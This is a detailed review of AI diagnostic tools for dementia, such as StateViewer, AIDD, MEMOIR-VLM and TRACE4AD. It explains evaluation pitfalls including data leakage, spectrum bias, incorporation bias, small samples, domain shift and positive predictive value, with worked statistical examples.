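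*Real-World Multimodal Machine Learning for Risk Enrichment Across the Alzheimer's Disease Spectrum* describes models that used clinical measures, MRI and FDG-PET to separate Alzheimer's disease from MCI. Reduced sugar use towards the back of the brain contributed most to the result, while the two groups' MRI measurements overlapped considerably.

The location of the dark areas also helps identify the cause. Alzheimer's disease typically affects regions involved in memory and processing, Lewy body dementia those involved in attention and movement, and frontotemporal dementia those responsible for language and behaviour. These patterns do not directly show the proteins behind the damage. In a review of eight studies that used FDG-PET to predict whether someone had amyloid in the brain, the median AUC was 0.83, according to *Correlation and Interchangeability of Amyloid, Tau, and Glucose Metabolism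 PET*. FDG-PET is therefore useful, especially as it is more widely available than amyloid PET, but it is probably not accurate enough to decide who should receive a drug that removes amyloid.

### StateViewer

StateViewer, the Mayo Clinic's scan reader, is the best-known classifier for FDG-PET. Barnard, Botha and colleagues built it with scans from 3,671 people who had either no impairment or one of nine conditions (*An FDG-PET-Based Machine Learning Framework*, 2025). It uses a method called neighbour matching, which, in simplified terms, reduces a new scan to a set of numbers, finds the stored scans with the most similar numbers and checks what those patients had. If most of the closest matches came from people with Lewy body dementia, that diagnosis gets a high score. The doctor also sees a coloured map of the brain areas that contributed to the result.

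*The Evolving Role of FDG–PET in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* reports that StateViewer offers up to three possible diagnoses, depending on the threshold the user sets. A doctor can question this kind of answer more easily than a bare probability. The review also reports that a doctor and the program together were more accurate than either alone, whereas in the NeuroQuant study the software alone did best.

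Barnard and colleagues report a sensitivity of 89% and an AUC of 0.93 across the nine conditions. They also tested the model on scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large North American research dataset. The AUC is more useful here, because sensitivity is hard to interpret without the specificity. According to Mayo Clinic's press release of June 2025, the model identified the type of dementia in 88% of cases.

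Barnard and colleagues found that readers using StateViewer had 3.3 times greater odds of a correct diagnosis, with a margin of 1.1 either way. The press release, which also said that doctors using the tool read scans "nearly twice as fast", wrongly described this as up to three times greater accuracy. Odds are the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones. If readers get 60 out of 100 scans right without the tool, their odds are 60/40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 3.3 gives 4.95, or about 83 right out of 100. Readers who started at 80 would reach about 93. Either gain would be valuable, but neither triples accuracy, which is impossible for anyone who already gets more than a third of the answers right.

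The ratio also comes from a narrow test, in which readers had to tell Lewy body dementia from posterior cortical atrophy, a condition that usually results from Alzheimer's disease and first affects vision. The team chose these two because they affect similar parts of the brain and are hard to distinguish by eye. A tool can help more there than with a typical case of Alzheimer's disease, where a specialist may already recognise the pattern, so the study cannot show how much StateViewer would help across all nine conditions. Barnard and colleagues add that the people scanned were quite uniform and in some respects do not represent other populations.

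In December 2024, the Mayo Clinic described StateViewer as a research tool for patients in its Alzheimer's treatment clinic, where specialists could review the output at a weekly case conference. By August 2026, StateViewer was helping doctors there distinguish 14 conditions, its lead neurologist, David Jones, told Spichak (2026) in *How AI Could Help Doctors Diagnose the Right Dementia*. One of the additions is normal pressure hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid that surgeons can often treat. Doctors elsewhere cannot yet buy StateViewer, though the Mayo Clinic is working to commercialise it.

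### Water movement and Lewy body dementia

Doctors often mistake Lewy body dementia for Alzheimer's disease, which matters because some antipsychotic drugs can be dangerous for people with Lewy body dementia. Researchers at the University of Florida have tried to tell the two apart using a type of MRI that tracks the movement of water. In healthy tissue, cell walls and fibres obstruct water molecules, but water moves freely in the gaps between cells, which inflammation and cell loss tend to enlarge. Free-water imaging estimates how much of the water in each voxel (a small block of the scan) is moving freely, and the software looks for areas where this amount has changed.

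Spichak reports that the team trained its model, AIDD, on 310 scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, people with Lewy body dementia and healthy volunteers. On just over 70 new scans, AIDD told the two dementias apart 99% of the time and separated dementia from healthy ageing more than 90% of the time. For 13 participants, the researchers could compare the model's result with a brain examination after death. The University of Florida's *As dementia cases rise, UF researchers develop a breakthrough AI tool* (2026) calls the accuracy "near-perfect".

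The model's accuracy may be much lower in a clinic, because the study excluded people with Lewy body dementia who had amyloid in the brain. Many people with the disease do have amyloid, and doctors find them the hardest to tell from people with Alzheimer's disease, so leaving them out made the task easier. If the Alzheimer's patients all had amyloid, an amyloid test could have separated the two groups just as well without AI. The researchers plan to try the model on people with both Lewy body dementia and amyloid. The test set was also so small that one more error would have lowered the accuracy by more than one percentage point.

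It is uncertain how easily clinics could adopt the method. David Vaillancourt, who led the study, told Spichak that dementia assessments routinely include this type of scan. But Gidwani and colleagues describe diffusion MRI, the family this scan belongs to, as slower, easily spoiled by movement and not always part of a clinic's protocol. Many hospitals take a brief diffusion scan to look for strokes, but it may lack the detail this software needs. A company called neuropacs is commercialising the method and already has US clearance for a related tool for Parkinson's disease and similar disorders.

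### Brain age

Some models estimate how old a brain looks instead of identifying a disease. Developers train them on scans of healthy people of known ages. The model then estimates the age of a new patient's brain, and the score is that estimate minus the patient's real age. If the model estimates that a 65-year-old woman's brain is 70, her score is +5.

Researchers in Amsterdam tested this in 799 memory clinic patients, 412 with subjective cognitive decline and 387 with MCI, according to HospiMedica International's *AI-Derived Brain Age from MRI Predicts Future Dementia Risk* (2026). Each extra year of brain age went with a 6% higher risk of developing dementia. These increases multiply, so the woman's five extra years would mean a risk about 34% higher. After the researchers accounted for what radiologists could already see on the scans, each extra year of brain age still went with a 4%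 higher risk.

Nearly all of the benefit was for people with subjective decline, whose risk rose by 9% per year of brain age. In people with MCI, the score added little to the radiologists' ratings. This makes sense, since a sensitive measure is less necessary once the brain has visibly shrunk. The score could be useful for people who worry about their memory but have normal test results, whom clinics find hard to advise.

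Patients with subjective decline whose brains looked at least 2.6 years younger than their actual age had a 91–99% chance of remaining free of dementia over the next two to ten years. Most people with subjective decline do not develop dementia within a few years anyway, so the result is useful only to the extent that these patients did better than the others in their group. A younger-looking brain may be a good reason to space out check-ups, but the method does not identify which disease, if any, is making a brain look old. The researchers want more studies before clinics use it routinely.

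### Adding cognitive scores

A memory test detects a problem without identifying its cause, so many researchers combine it with a brain scan, which shows damage but not how well the person copes with it. The simplest way is to make a table with one row per patient and columns for measures such as hippocampal volume, memory score and age, then fit a logistic regression or similar model to it.

*Robust and interpretable AI-guided marker for early dementia prediction*, from the University of Cambridge, describes a model that predicts which people with MCI will develop dementia from Alzheimer's disease. The model uses only cognitive test scores and grey matter loss on MRI, because both research studies and ordinary clinics collect them. It correctly identified 82% of the people who got worse and 81% of those who remained stable, with an AUC of 0.84. The index it produces also predicted decline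 better than cognitive scores or grey matter alone.

The team then tested the model on patients from memory clinics in the UK and Singapore and compared its predictions with what later happened to the patients. Few scan models have passed a test that used real outcomes from everyday patients in different countries. Leaving out PET and spinal fluid data may have made the model somewhat less accurate, but it means many more clinics could use it.

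TRACE4AD, a commercial program, also analyses MRI scans and cognitive tests. Aresta, Nemni and colleagues (2026), in *AI‐based staging, causal hypothesis and progression of subjects at risk of Alzheimer's*, describe a multicentre study of 796 people, but 705 of them came from ADNI and the other 91 from three Italian centres, so the evidence for the program is narrower than it looks. Because the researchers pooled everyone, good results in ADNI could hide poor ones in Italy. At least one of the researchers works for DeepTrace Technologies, the company that makes the software.

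TRACE4AD predicted who would progress to Alzheimer's dementia within two years with a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 82%. Its assessments of how impaired people were also agreed well with doctors' assessments. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.70 for recognising MCI and 0.90 for more severe dementia. Some of that agreement is expected because the doctors and the software both relied on cognitive tests.

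The study provides little evidence that TRACE4AD can recognise causes of symptoms other than Alzheimer's disease. When the program attributed someone's symptoms to Alzheimer's, its answer matched biological test results 91% of the time, and when it ruled the disease out, it was always right. Its overall accuracy was also 91%, which is possible only if it attributed symptoms to Alzheimer's in about nine in ten people or more. A program that did so for everyone might have been nearly as accurate.

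European researchers tested a combined tool more directly by giving doctors PredictND, which compares a patient's test results and scans with those of earlier patients. *Potential New Approaches for Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias*, which reviewed the results, reports that the doctors changed the suspected cause in 13% of cases and felt more confident in their diagnoses, but were not significantly more accurate. Greater confidence can spare patients further tests, but without greater accuracy it also makes doctors more confident in wrong diagnoses.

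### When an input is missing

Patients seldom have every test. Even in ADNI, a well-funded research project, only 39% of the 2,363 people that Gidwani and colleagues studied had a usable diffusion scan. The usual ways of handling missing data all have drawbacks. Leaving out everyone with incomplete data means training the model on an unusual group. Filling in the average works tolerably for one missing score but makes no sense for a whole scan. Another model can generate the missing scan, but the result may show false damage or omit real damage.

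Gidwani and colleagues built MEMOIR-VLM, a model that does not generate artificial scans. It has three separate networks, one for ordinary MRI, one for diffusion MRI, and one for four cognitive scores and APOE, a gene that affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Each network turns its input into a list of 512 numbers. The model then calculates a weight for each list, combines the lists into one, and uses it to predict the diagnosis.

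For one patient, the model might give a weight of 0.6 to the cognitive scores, 0.3 to the ordinary MRI and 0.1 to the diffusion scan. If the diffusion scan is missing, the model ignores it and shares its weight among the others in proportion, so the cognitive scores get 0.67 and the MRI 0.33. To prepare the model for missing data, the researchers randomly hid the diffusion scan 30% of the time during training, the ordinary MRI 10% and the cognitive scores 5%, so that it could not depend entirely on any one of them. When only a single score was missing, they still filled it in with the average.

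Data in a clinic often go missing for a reason, so hiding inputs at random does not quite reproduce what happens there. A man may have no memory score because he was too confused to finish the test. The missing score is then a clue to his condition, and a model that ignores it, or fills in an average score, will make him look healthier than he is.

The researchers also tested the finished model on OASIS-3, a separate dataset of 1,048 people that had no processed diffusion scans. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, fell from 91.3% in ADNI to 78.7%. These figures are not directly comparable because the model had a harder task in OASIS-3. It had to separate healthy people from everyone with an impairment, including mild ones, whereas in ADNI it separated them only from people with dementia.

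Sorting people into healthy, MCI and dementia is a fairer comparison because the task was the same in both datasets. Balanced accuracy fell from 68.2% to 52.4%, where guessing would give 33.3%. The missing diffusion scans are unlikely to explain the drop, because the model did just as well on this task in ADNI without them (68.3%). The masking let the model run without one of its inputs, as designed, but did not protect it against differences in hospitals, scanners and patients.

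### How much the scan contributes

MEMOIR-VLM also helps test whether a combined model needs the scan at all, because the researchers could switch off one input at a time. The table gives balanced accuracy on the 474 people from ADNI they set aside for testing.

| Inputs | Healthy, MCI or dementia | Healthy or dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scores and APOE | 66.6% | 89.3% |
| The same, with ordinary MRI | 68.3% | 90.6% |
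| The same, with diffusion MRI | 70.1% | 91.0% |
| All three | 68.2% | 91.3% |
| A separate, simpler network with only cognitive scores and APOE | 70.5% | 92.4% |

The scans added little. The only statistically significant gain came from diffusion MRI, which raised the result on the three-way task from 66.6% to 70.1%. A much simpler network reached 70.5% without scans. With the scans but no cognitive scores, the model separated healthy people from those with dementia about 84% of the time. A scan could help when someone cannot take a cognitive test, for example because of a language barrier, but a clinic that already has the scores would gain almost nothing from this model.

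The reference standard explains part of this. Doctors in ADNI rely heavily on cognitive tests to decide whether someone is healthy or has MCI or dementia, so a model given cognitive scores already has most of what it needs to reproduce their decision. The model's imaging networks may also have been weak. Software can normally tell a person's sex from an MRI scan more than 90% of the time, but MEMOIR-VLM was right only about 56% of the time, which suggests that it missed much of the information in the images and that a better network might find more.

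Gidwani and colleagues also added a language model that describes each case in words and can answer questions about it. The software finds similar patients in the training set and passes their descriptions to the language model, Mistral 7B. This system appeared to diagnose 94.7% of test cases correctly, compared with 68.2% for the underlying model, but the result was inflated because the software chose similar patients partly by matching written descriptions, and each test patient's description included the diagnosis. When the researchers removed the diagnoses from all the descriptions, Mistral's accuracy fell to 47.3%. The best of the three language models they tried reached 65.3%, slightly worse than taking the most common diagnosis among the similar patients (67.3%).

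They now present the language model as a way to explain a result and show comparable cases, and leave the diagnosis to the rest of the system. To show that a scan adds value to a combined model, researchers would need to test the model on a question that cognitive scores cannot largely answer on their own, such as which disease is causing the symptoms, and check its answers against biological tests or autopsy.

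## Why accuracy falls outside the original study

MEMOIR-VLM, the combined scan model, was much less accurate on an outside dataset than on ADNI. Such drops are common. The 2025 review *Diagnostic and prognostic multimodal prediction models in Alzheimer's disease* covered 11 studies that compared AUCs on the developers' own data and on outside data, and in eight of them the AUC was lower on the outside data.

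Sometimes the accuracy reported in the original study was too high because of a mistake in the testing, participants who were easy to classify, or luck. In other cases the figure was right for that study, but the model works less well with other people, scanners or clinics. Better testing would correct an inflated figure, but a model that doesn't suit a new clinic needs adjusting or retraining.

### The same brain in both sets

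Many researchers cut MRI scans into flat pictures, called slices, because a network needs less computing power to process them. Akhavan Aghdam, Bozdag and Saeed (2025), in *Machine-learning models for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis using neuroimaging data*, cite 19 structural MRI studies that worked this way. The method is sound as long as the researchers keep all of each person's slices in either the training set or the test set.

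Suppose a team has ten slices from each of 200 people, shuffles all 2,000 and puts 80% of them in the training set. For any test slice, there is about a one in two million chance (0.2⁹) that none of the same person's other nine slices is in the training set. Slices of the same brain look much alike, so the network can match a test slice to a brain it was trained on and output that person's diagnosis, without having learned anything about Alzheimer's disease. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model during training.

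Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured how much this inflates accuracy. They trained three networks to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, using scans from ADNI and from OASIS, another public collection. They divided the data both ways and compared the share of test slices each network classified correctly.

| Data | Each person in one set only | Slices shuffled |
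|---|---|---|
| ADNI, 200 people | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| OASIS, 200 people | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| OASIS, 34 people | 54–57% | 99% |
| OASIS, 200 people with random diagnoses | 49–53% | 94–96% |

The last row shows the problem most clearly, because Yagis and colleagues gave each person a diagnosis at random. The scans held no information about the diagnosis, so the networks could score above 90% only by recognising people. The 34-person dataset is also worrying. Real accuracy fell with fewer people while the inflated figure stayed near 100%, so a small study with this mistake can look more accurate than a large study without it.

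The gap of nearly 30 points in ADNI may be larger than usual. These networks memorised their training slices almost perfectly, and the team acknowledges that better-controlled networks might have done better on new people. But Wen and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that shuffling slices raised balanced accuracy from 79% to 100% in 666 people from ADNI.

Yagis and colleagues list nine published studies of Alzheimer's disease or MCI that clearly made this mistake and reported accuracies from 90% to almost 100%. One of them, by Hon and Khan, reported 96%. A similar network reached 66% on the same data when each person was kept in one set.

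Leakage can also occur when developers enlarge a dataset. They often do this by adding rotated or flipped copies of each image, and if they add them before dividing the dataset, copies of one image can land in both sets. Leakage also occurs if they use everyone's data to choose the most useful features, or keep adjusting the model until it does well on the test set. It can affect brain-wave recordings as well as scans. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, a network identified Alzheimer's disease from short segments of these recordings with 99.8% accuracy when the researchers divided the segments without regard to which person they came from.

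This problem is easily prevented by keeping all of one person's data in the same set. The 2026 study of *PredatorNet*, an MRI classifier, did this by grouping slices by participant number before dividing them. *Progression-Aware and Explainable CNN–Transformer Framework for Multiclass Alzheimer’s Disease Staging Using MRI*, also from 2026, is less clear. It describes its testing as free of leakage because the team divided the images before making altered copies. It says that the slices were organised by subject, but also that treating slices as independent "follows established practice", so a reader cannot be sure that each person's slices stayed together.

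### Obvious cases and very healthy volunteers

A study can divide its data properly and still test the model on an easy task. Studies tend to recruit people with typical Alzheimer's disease and compare them with healthy volunteers. A memory clinic sees people with early or unusual symptoms, and others whose poor memory comes from depression, bad sleep or medicines. Accuracy measured on the clear-cut groups therefore overestimates accuracy in the clinic, an effect called spectrum bias.

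Here is an invented example. A test catches 95% of people with obvious dementia but only 65% of those at an early stage. It clears 95% of healthy volunteers but only 75% of people with depression or poor sleep. A study of obvious cases and healthy volunteers would report a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. At a clinic, perhaps 60% of the people with dementia are at an early stage, and 80% of those without it are depressed or sleeping badly. There, the figures would be:

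sensitivity = 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 65% = 77%

specificity = 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 75% = 79%

The test itself has not changed at all.

*Artificial intelligence for diagnostic and prognostic neuroimaging in dementia* (Borchert, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023), a review of 255 studies, describes a model trained on ADNI that recognised Alzheimer's disease with an AUC of 0.96 in ADNI but 0.76 in memory clinics. Different scanners may account for some of that fall, so spectrum bias may not explain all of it. Spectrum bias may also help explain why the digital clock test and the paper test given alongside it did much worse in a study where most of the impaired people had mild problems, although that study also defined impairment differently.

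Borchert and colleagues also found that ADNI's patients almost all have Alzheimer's disease or the kind of MCI that mainly affects memory. A model trained on their scans does not learn to identify frontotemporal dementia. Of the 255 studies, only 17 included a group with another type of dementia, and only two focused on vascular dementia.

Researchers can avoid most of this by testing a model on consecutive referrals, meaning everyone sent to a clinic over some period, including people who are hard to classify. This takes longer and produces lower accuracy, but that accuracy may fall less when the model is used elsewhere. BioCog, the Swedish tablet test built on memory clinic patients, lost little accuracy in primary care.

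### Scores that help to decide the diagnosis

Some models do well because of incorporation bias, which means their inputs include information used to make the diagnoses they are judged against. MEMOIR-VLM, for example, received cognitive scores of the kind that doctors in ADNI rely on for their diagnoses.

The entry rules for ADNI show how strong the effect can be. *Reliability and diagnostic performance of an automated MRI-based classifier compared with radiologists* (Zholshybek, Abdurakhmanova and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules for its participants. Healthy people had to score 24 to 30 on the MMSE and 0 on the Clinical Dementia Rating, which is based on an interview about memory and daily life. People with Alzheimer's disease had to score 20 to 26 on the MMSE and 0.5 or 1 on the Clinical Dementia Rating.

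A model that received the Clinical Dementia Rating could separate these groups perfectly by labelling every score above 0 as Alzheimer's disease. With the MMSE, it could correctly classify everyone who scored below 24 or above 26, and would only have to learn how to separate people who scored 24 to 26. Zholshybek and colleagues' classifier avoids this problem because it uses only the scan, age and sex.

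Predicting future decline is less circular because the outcome depends on a later assessment, but some circularity remains. Someone who scores just above the boundary for dementia needs to lose only a point or two to cross it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding machine learning applications in dementia research and clinical practice*, describe a model by Mofrad and colleagues that predicted which people with MCI would get worse. It was right 76% of the time with cognitive scores alone and 77% with MRI added.

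Such high accuracy may not carry over to a clinic where doctors give the same tests less weight. Researchers can judge the model against something that does not use its inputs, such as an amyloid scan or an autopsy. At least, they can report how well the cognitive scores do alone.

### Eighteen patients

Zholshybek and colleagues tested their classifier, cognitiveTree, on 18 people with Alzheimer's disease and 20 healthy people. It correctly identified 10 of the 18 (56%) and 15 of the 20 (75%).

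Suppose it had done much better and identified 17 of the 18. A sensitivity of 94% sounds excellent, but 18 people are too few to establish it. If the true sensitivity is p, the chance of getting 17 or more right is:

p¹⁸ + 18 × p¹⁷ × (1 − p)

With a true sensitivity of 73%, that chance is just under 3%, so the result would be unlikely but not absurd. Statisticians usually keep every possible true sensitivity for which a result at least this high and a result at least this low each have a chance of 2.5% or more. The resulting range, the 95% confidence interval, runs from about 73% to 99.9%, so the test could be nearly perfect or could miss more than a quarter of patients. With 170 correct out of 180, also 94%, the range would be about 90% to 97%.

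The paper's interval for the observed sensitivity, 40% to 72%, is too narrow. It matches a calculation based on all 38 people, although the 20 healthy ones provide no information about sensitivity. The method named in the paper gives about 34% to 75% when applied to the 18 patients alone.

The comparison with radiologists is also shaky. The classifier's AUC was 0.90, against 0.71 and 0.62 for two radiologists. Its lead over the better radiologist was 0.19, but the team calculated that the study could reliably detect only a difference of 0.21 or more.

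A larger sample would not settle whether the cognitiveTree classifier was tested on some of the same people whose scans were used to build it. Its developers used 37,594 scans from 20 public databases, and Zholshybek and colleagues tested it on scans from ADNI, one of the best-known public databases. They do not say whether ADNI was among the 20.

Published accuracy figures are too high because lucky results get more attention. Small samples alone do not raise accuracy on average, since bad luck is as common as good. Suppose 20 teams each try a test with a true sensitivity of 80% on 18 patients. About two of the teams will get 17 or more right by chance. If only those two publish, readers will see a sensitivity of 94% or more, and the next study will probably find something closer to 80%.

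Readers could see this from a confidence interval beside each result, but most studies don't give one. Of the 84 studies in Borchert and colleagues' review that gave an AUC for separating Alzheimer's disease from healthy ageing, only 11 gave a confidence interval, and five of those did not specify whether it was a 95% interval.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that the reference diagnosis is correct. Borchert and colleagues say that up to 20% of people may get the wrong diagnosis. That figure is for diagnosis in general, and specialists with biological tests probably do better, but it is still useful for working out how wrong diagnoses affect measured accuracy.

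Suppose 20% of the diagnoses in a test set are wrong. A perfect test would disagree with all of them and appear to be 80% accurate. For an imperfect test that chooses between two answers, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the doctors', the formula is:

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

Here a is the test's true accuracy and e is the share of wrong diagnoses. A test that is right 90% of the time would score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, or 74%.

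A model that matches 95% of these diagnoses must be repeating most of the doctors' mistakes. Its true accuracy could be as low as 75% and can be no higher than 85%, which it reaches only if every diagnosis it differs from is wrong. A very high score against doubtful diagnoses is therefore a reason for suspicion. Diagnoses in ADNI are probably much more accurate than this, because the study selects typical cases and follows them for years, so a score of 95% is possible there.

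Doctors' mistakes also tend to follow a pattern. Wang and colleagues note that doctors sometimes diagnose vascular, Lewy body or frontotemporal dementia as Alzheimer's disease. If a model has learned the diagnostic habits of one hospital's doctors, its measured accuracy will fall at a hospital where doctors make different mistakes, even if it reads brain scans as well as before.

When a diagnosis depends on whether someone later develops dementia, it also depends on how long researchers follow them. In a three-year study of people with MCI, someone who develops dementia after 38 months counts as stable. The cut-off is arbitrary, and researchers choose different ones. Borchert and colleagues found 42 studies that predicted dementia within a fixed period, which ranged from one year to ten. A correct three-year prediction may look wrong when another team checks it at 18 months.

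Better reference standards would help most. Wang and colleagues recommend wider use of amyloid scans and blood tests, along with longer follow-up. A cheaper step is to have two or more doctors diagnose each person independently and to report how often they disagree, because a model cannot be expected to agree with a doctor much more often than another doctor does.

### What changes between one clinic and the next

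Even when a model's accuracy has been measured properly, it can be lower in a new setting. In *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, Huang, Su and colleagues (2026) divide the possible differences between the two settings, known as domain shift, into three types. They write X for the measurements and Y for the diagnosis.

A change in the inputs, P(X), means the measurements look different. A new scanner may show sharper edges between grey and white matter, or a clinic may use a different microphone or language. The patients may be just as ill, but the model receives numbers unlike those it was trained on.

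A change in prevalence, P(Y), means the condition is more or less common. Suppose half the people in the training set had dementia, and the model gives a new patient a score of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. In a clinic where only one person in ten has dementia, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the patient's odds are 4 to 9 and the probability is about 31%. This correction is easy, but it works only if the model's input data for people with dementia follow the same pattern in both places.

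The third type is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of a diagnosis given the measurements, so the same scan or score leads to a different diagnosis. New diagnostic criteria can cause this immediately, for example if a definition of Alzheimer's disease stops requiring symptoms. Adjusting the scanner will not fix a model trained on the old criteria.

Huang and colleagues also separate six ways in which a model might have to generalise, and judge which of them researchers have studied.

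| Kind of generalisation | Does the model still work with... | Attention from researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | another scanner, microphone or recording method? | Most |
| Site or geographic | another hospital, region or type of clinic? | Some |
| Population | people of another age, language, education or ethnic group? | Little |
| Clinical task | another question, such as MCI instead of dementia? | Little |
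| Temporal | patients seen years later, under newer criteria? | Little |
| Workflow | missing tests, different staff and changed routines? | Little |

Researchers have probably concentrated on differences between scanners because the data are easy to get. A team can download scans from several machines in an afternoon, but it has to wait years to find out whether a model keeps working. The neglected problems, such as changes over time and missing tests, matter at least as much to a clinic, which will have patients with missing tests from the first day.

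### Adjusting a model to a new clinic

Suppose a model relies on the volume of the hippocampus, which averaged 6.6 cubic centimetres in its training set. At a new hospital the average is 6.2. The software could add 0.4 to every local measurement so that the averages match. This is a simple form of domain adaptation, in which developers use data from the new site to adjust a model. More complex methods train a network to produce similar internal numbers for scans from both sites.

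If the new scanner makes every hippocampus look smaller, the correction is right. But the hospital may instead have more patients with dementia, whose hippocampi really have shrunk. Adding 0.4 would then make sick people look healthier, and the model would miss some of them. No one can tell from the scans alone which explanation is true. That takes more information, for instance from scanning the same volunteers on both machines or diagnosing a group of local patients in the usual way.

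Using local diagnoses to adjust the model solves much of the problem but brings back several earlier ones. A small clinic may have only a few dozen suitable patients, and their diagnoses may be wrong. The clinic also needs other patients to test the adjusted model on, because the first group was used to adjust it. It may have to repeat the adjustment and testing when it replaces the scanner.

Domain generalisation requires no local data, so it suits clinics that have none to offer. Developers train the model on several datasets at once and favour patterns that hold in all of them, as the four-dataset speech study did with its markers. However, the model can only learn to ignore differences that appear in its training sets. If these all come from research centres, training does not prepare it for a busy general hospital.

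Huang and colleagues reviewed 83 studies of these two approaches and found encouraging improvements. They also found too little external validation, even though both approaches are meant to make models work outside the original study. Because so few studies of brain waves and eye movements were about dementia, the review included some that were not.

### How often anyone checks

External validation can expose most of these problems, but it is rare. In *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues (2026) reviewed 278 studies published since 2016 and found that only about 4%, or roughly 11, had tested a model on a truly independent group. The review left out preprints, so it covered only papers that had already passed a journal's checks.

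Much of the research also relies on one group of people. Of the 255 studies that Borchert and colleagues reviewed, 181 (71%) used ADNI, and 233 used only a single dataset. ADNI is popular because it has followed a large number of people for years with many kinds of test and shares its complete data with outside researchers, as *Differences in cohort study data affect external validation of artificial intelligence models* points out. But when hundreds of teams try their ideas on the same participants, the methods they keep may be those that happen to suit those participants. Even if a team avoids looking at its test set too often, it can't undo what the rest of the field has already learned from the same data.

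Akhavan Aghdam and colleagues tested this directly by repeating the original experiments with models whose code was public, then trying the models on other groups of people, including some from OASIS. The models generalised less well to the new groups. Differences in computing are unlikely to explain this, because the researchers kept the other computational factors the same.

*Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (2026) describes a careful external test. The team built its models on ADNI and two smaller datasets, then fixed everything, including the thresholds and the scaling of the inputs, before applying the models to OASIS-3. It also took steps to reduce the risk that the same people appeared in both OASIS-3 and a training dataset. That kind of overlap may have occurred in the four-dataset speech study.

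One task was to estimate people's current MMSE scores. The estimates were off by an average of only 1.8 points on a 30-point scale, but most people in such a dataset probably score near the top, so any guess in that region will be close. A measure called R² accounts for this. It is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for giving everyone the group's average score. Here it was −0.03, so by this measure the model did slightly worse than giving everyone the average. Predictions of the score at the next visit were better, with an R² of 0.24.

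External validation can be too easy as well. If the new group also consists of obvious cases and very healthy volunteers, a model may do well on it but still perform poorly in a clinic. That may be why the AUC did not fall in three of the 11 studies in the 2025 review. The most useful validation group resembles the patients who will eventually take the test, even if it comes from one hospital.

Readers can judge all this only if researchers describe what they did. Two checklists set out what a paper should report. TRIPOD+AI covers models that predict a diagnosis or outcome, and STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. Following them makes a study's flaws easier to spot but does not prevent them. Shared code helps even more, because it shows how the team divided the data. Yagis and colleagues used Hon and Khan's code to confirm that slices from the same people had reached both the training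 and test sets. Such checks are seldom possible. *Artificial Intelligence for Dementia Research Methods Optimization* cites a review of models that predict progression to Alzheimer's disease, in which 75% of the studies used public data but only 7% shared their code.

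## What a positive result means for the person tested

A test can be as accurate in a new clinic as it was in the original study and still be wrong about most of the people it flags there. Sensitivity and specificity describe how a test performs in people already known to have or not have the condition, but a patient with a positive result needs to know what proportion of people with that result have it. That proportion depends on how common the condition is among those tested.

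### From accuracy to a probability

The formula for the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are correct, is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of people tested who have the condition. The top of the fraction is the true positives, and the bottom is the true positives plus the false positives.

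A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% would be better than most of the AI tests described so far. If 1,000 people took it and 5% of them had dementia, it would flag 45 of the 50 people with dementia, but also 95 of the 950 without it. Only 45 of the 140 positive results would be correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 32%. If half of the 1,000 had dementia, as might happen at a memory clinic, the test would flag 450 people correctly and 50 wrongly, a PPV of 90%.

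Paper tests have the same problem. In *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2020), the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel that advises on preventive care, pooled 14 studies of the MMSE with 11,972 participants. The test had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 90% for dementia. Combining these figures with the USPSTF's estimates of how common dementia is in the United States gives a PPV for each age group.

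| Age | People with dementia | Positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 65–74 | 3.2% | 23% |
| 75–84 | 9.9% | 49% |
| 85 and over | 29.3% | 79% |

Real screening would probably do worse, because these prevalence figures include people who already have a diagnosis and would not need screening. The table also assumes that the MMSE is equally accurate at every age, which is unlikely.

The walking-sensor study from Japan reported a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 64.3%. If 200 of 1,000 people tested were impaired, the sensors would correctly flag about 192 of them and wrongly flag about 286 of the other 800. A positive result would raise a person's chance of being impaired from 20% to about 40%, so it would still be wrong more often than right. A negative result would lower the chance to about 1.5%, since only about 8 of the 522 people cleared would be impaired.

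A test with high sensitivity but low specificity is better at ruling impairment out than ruling it in, because few impaired people test negative but many healthy people test positive. However, the reassurance from a negative result depends on the sensitivity, which was measured in only 11 impaired people. That sample is too small to exclude a true sensitivity of 72%, in which case about 10% of the people who test negative would be impaired.

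### Choosing the threshold for the job

The right threshold depends on what the test is used for. The hypothetical test from the start of this report had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%. With a lower threshold, its sensitivity was 95% and its specificity 55%.

Suppose a clinic uses this test to sort 1,000 referred patients, half of whom have dementia. Lowering the threshold finds 50 more people with dementia and adds 125 unnecessary appointments, or 2.5 for each extra case. If a health service screens 1,000 people, 5% of whom have dementia, the same change finds 5 more cases and adds about 238 false alarms, or 48 for each extra case. The lower threshold may be sensible for sorting referrals but would be hard to defend for screening, unless a cheap second test followed.

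A clinic can also work out the threshold from the harm of each mistake. If p is the chance that a patient has dementia, referral does more good than harm when:

p × harm of missing a case > (1 − p) × harm of an unnecessary referral

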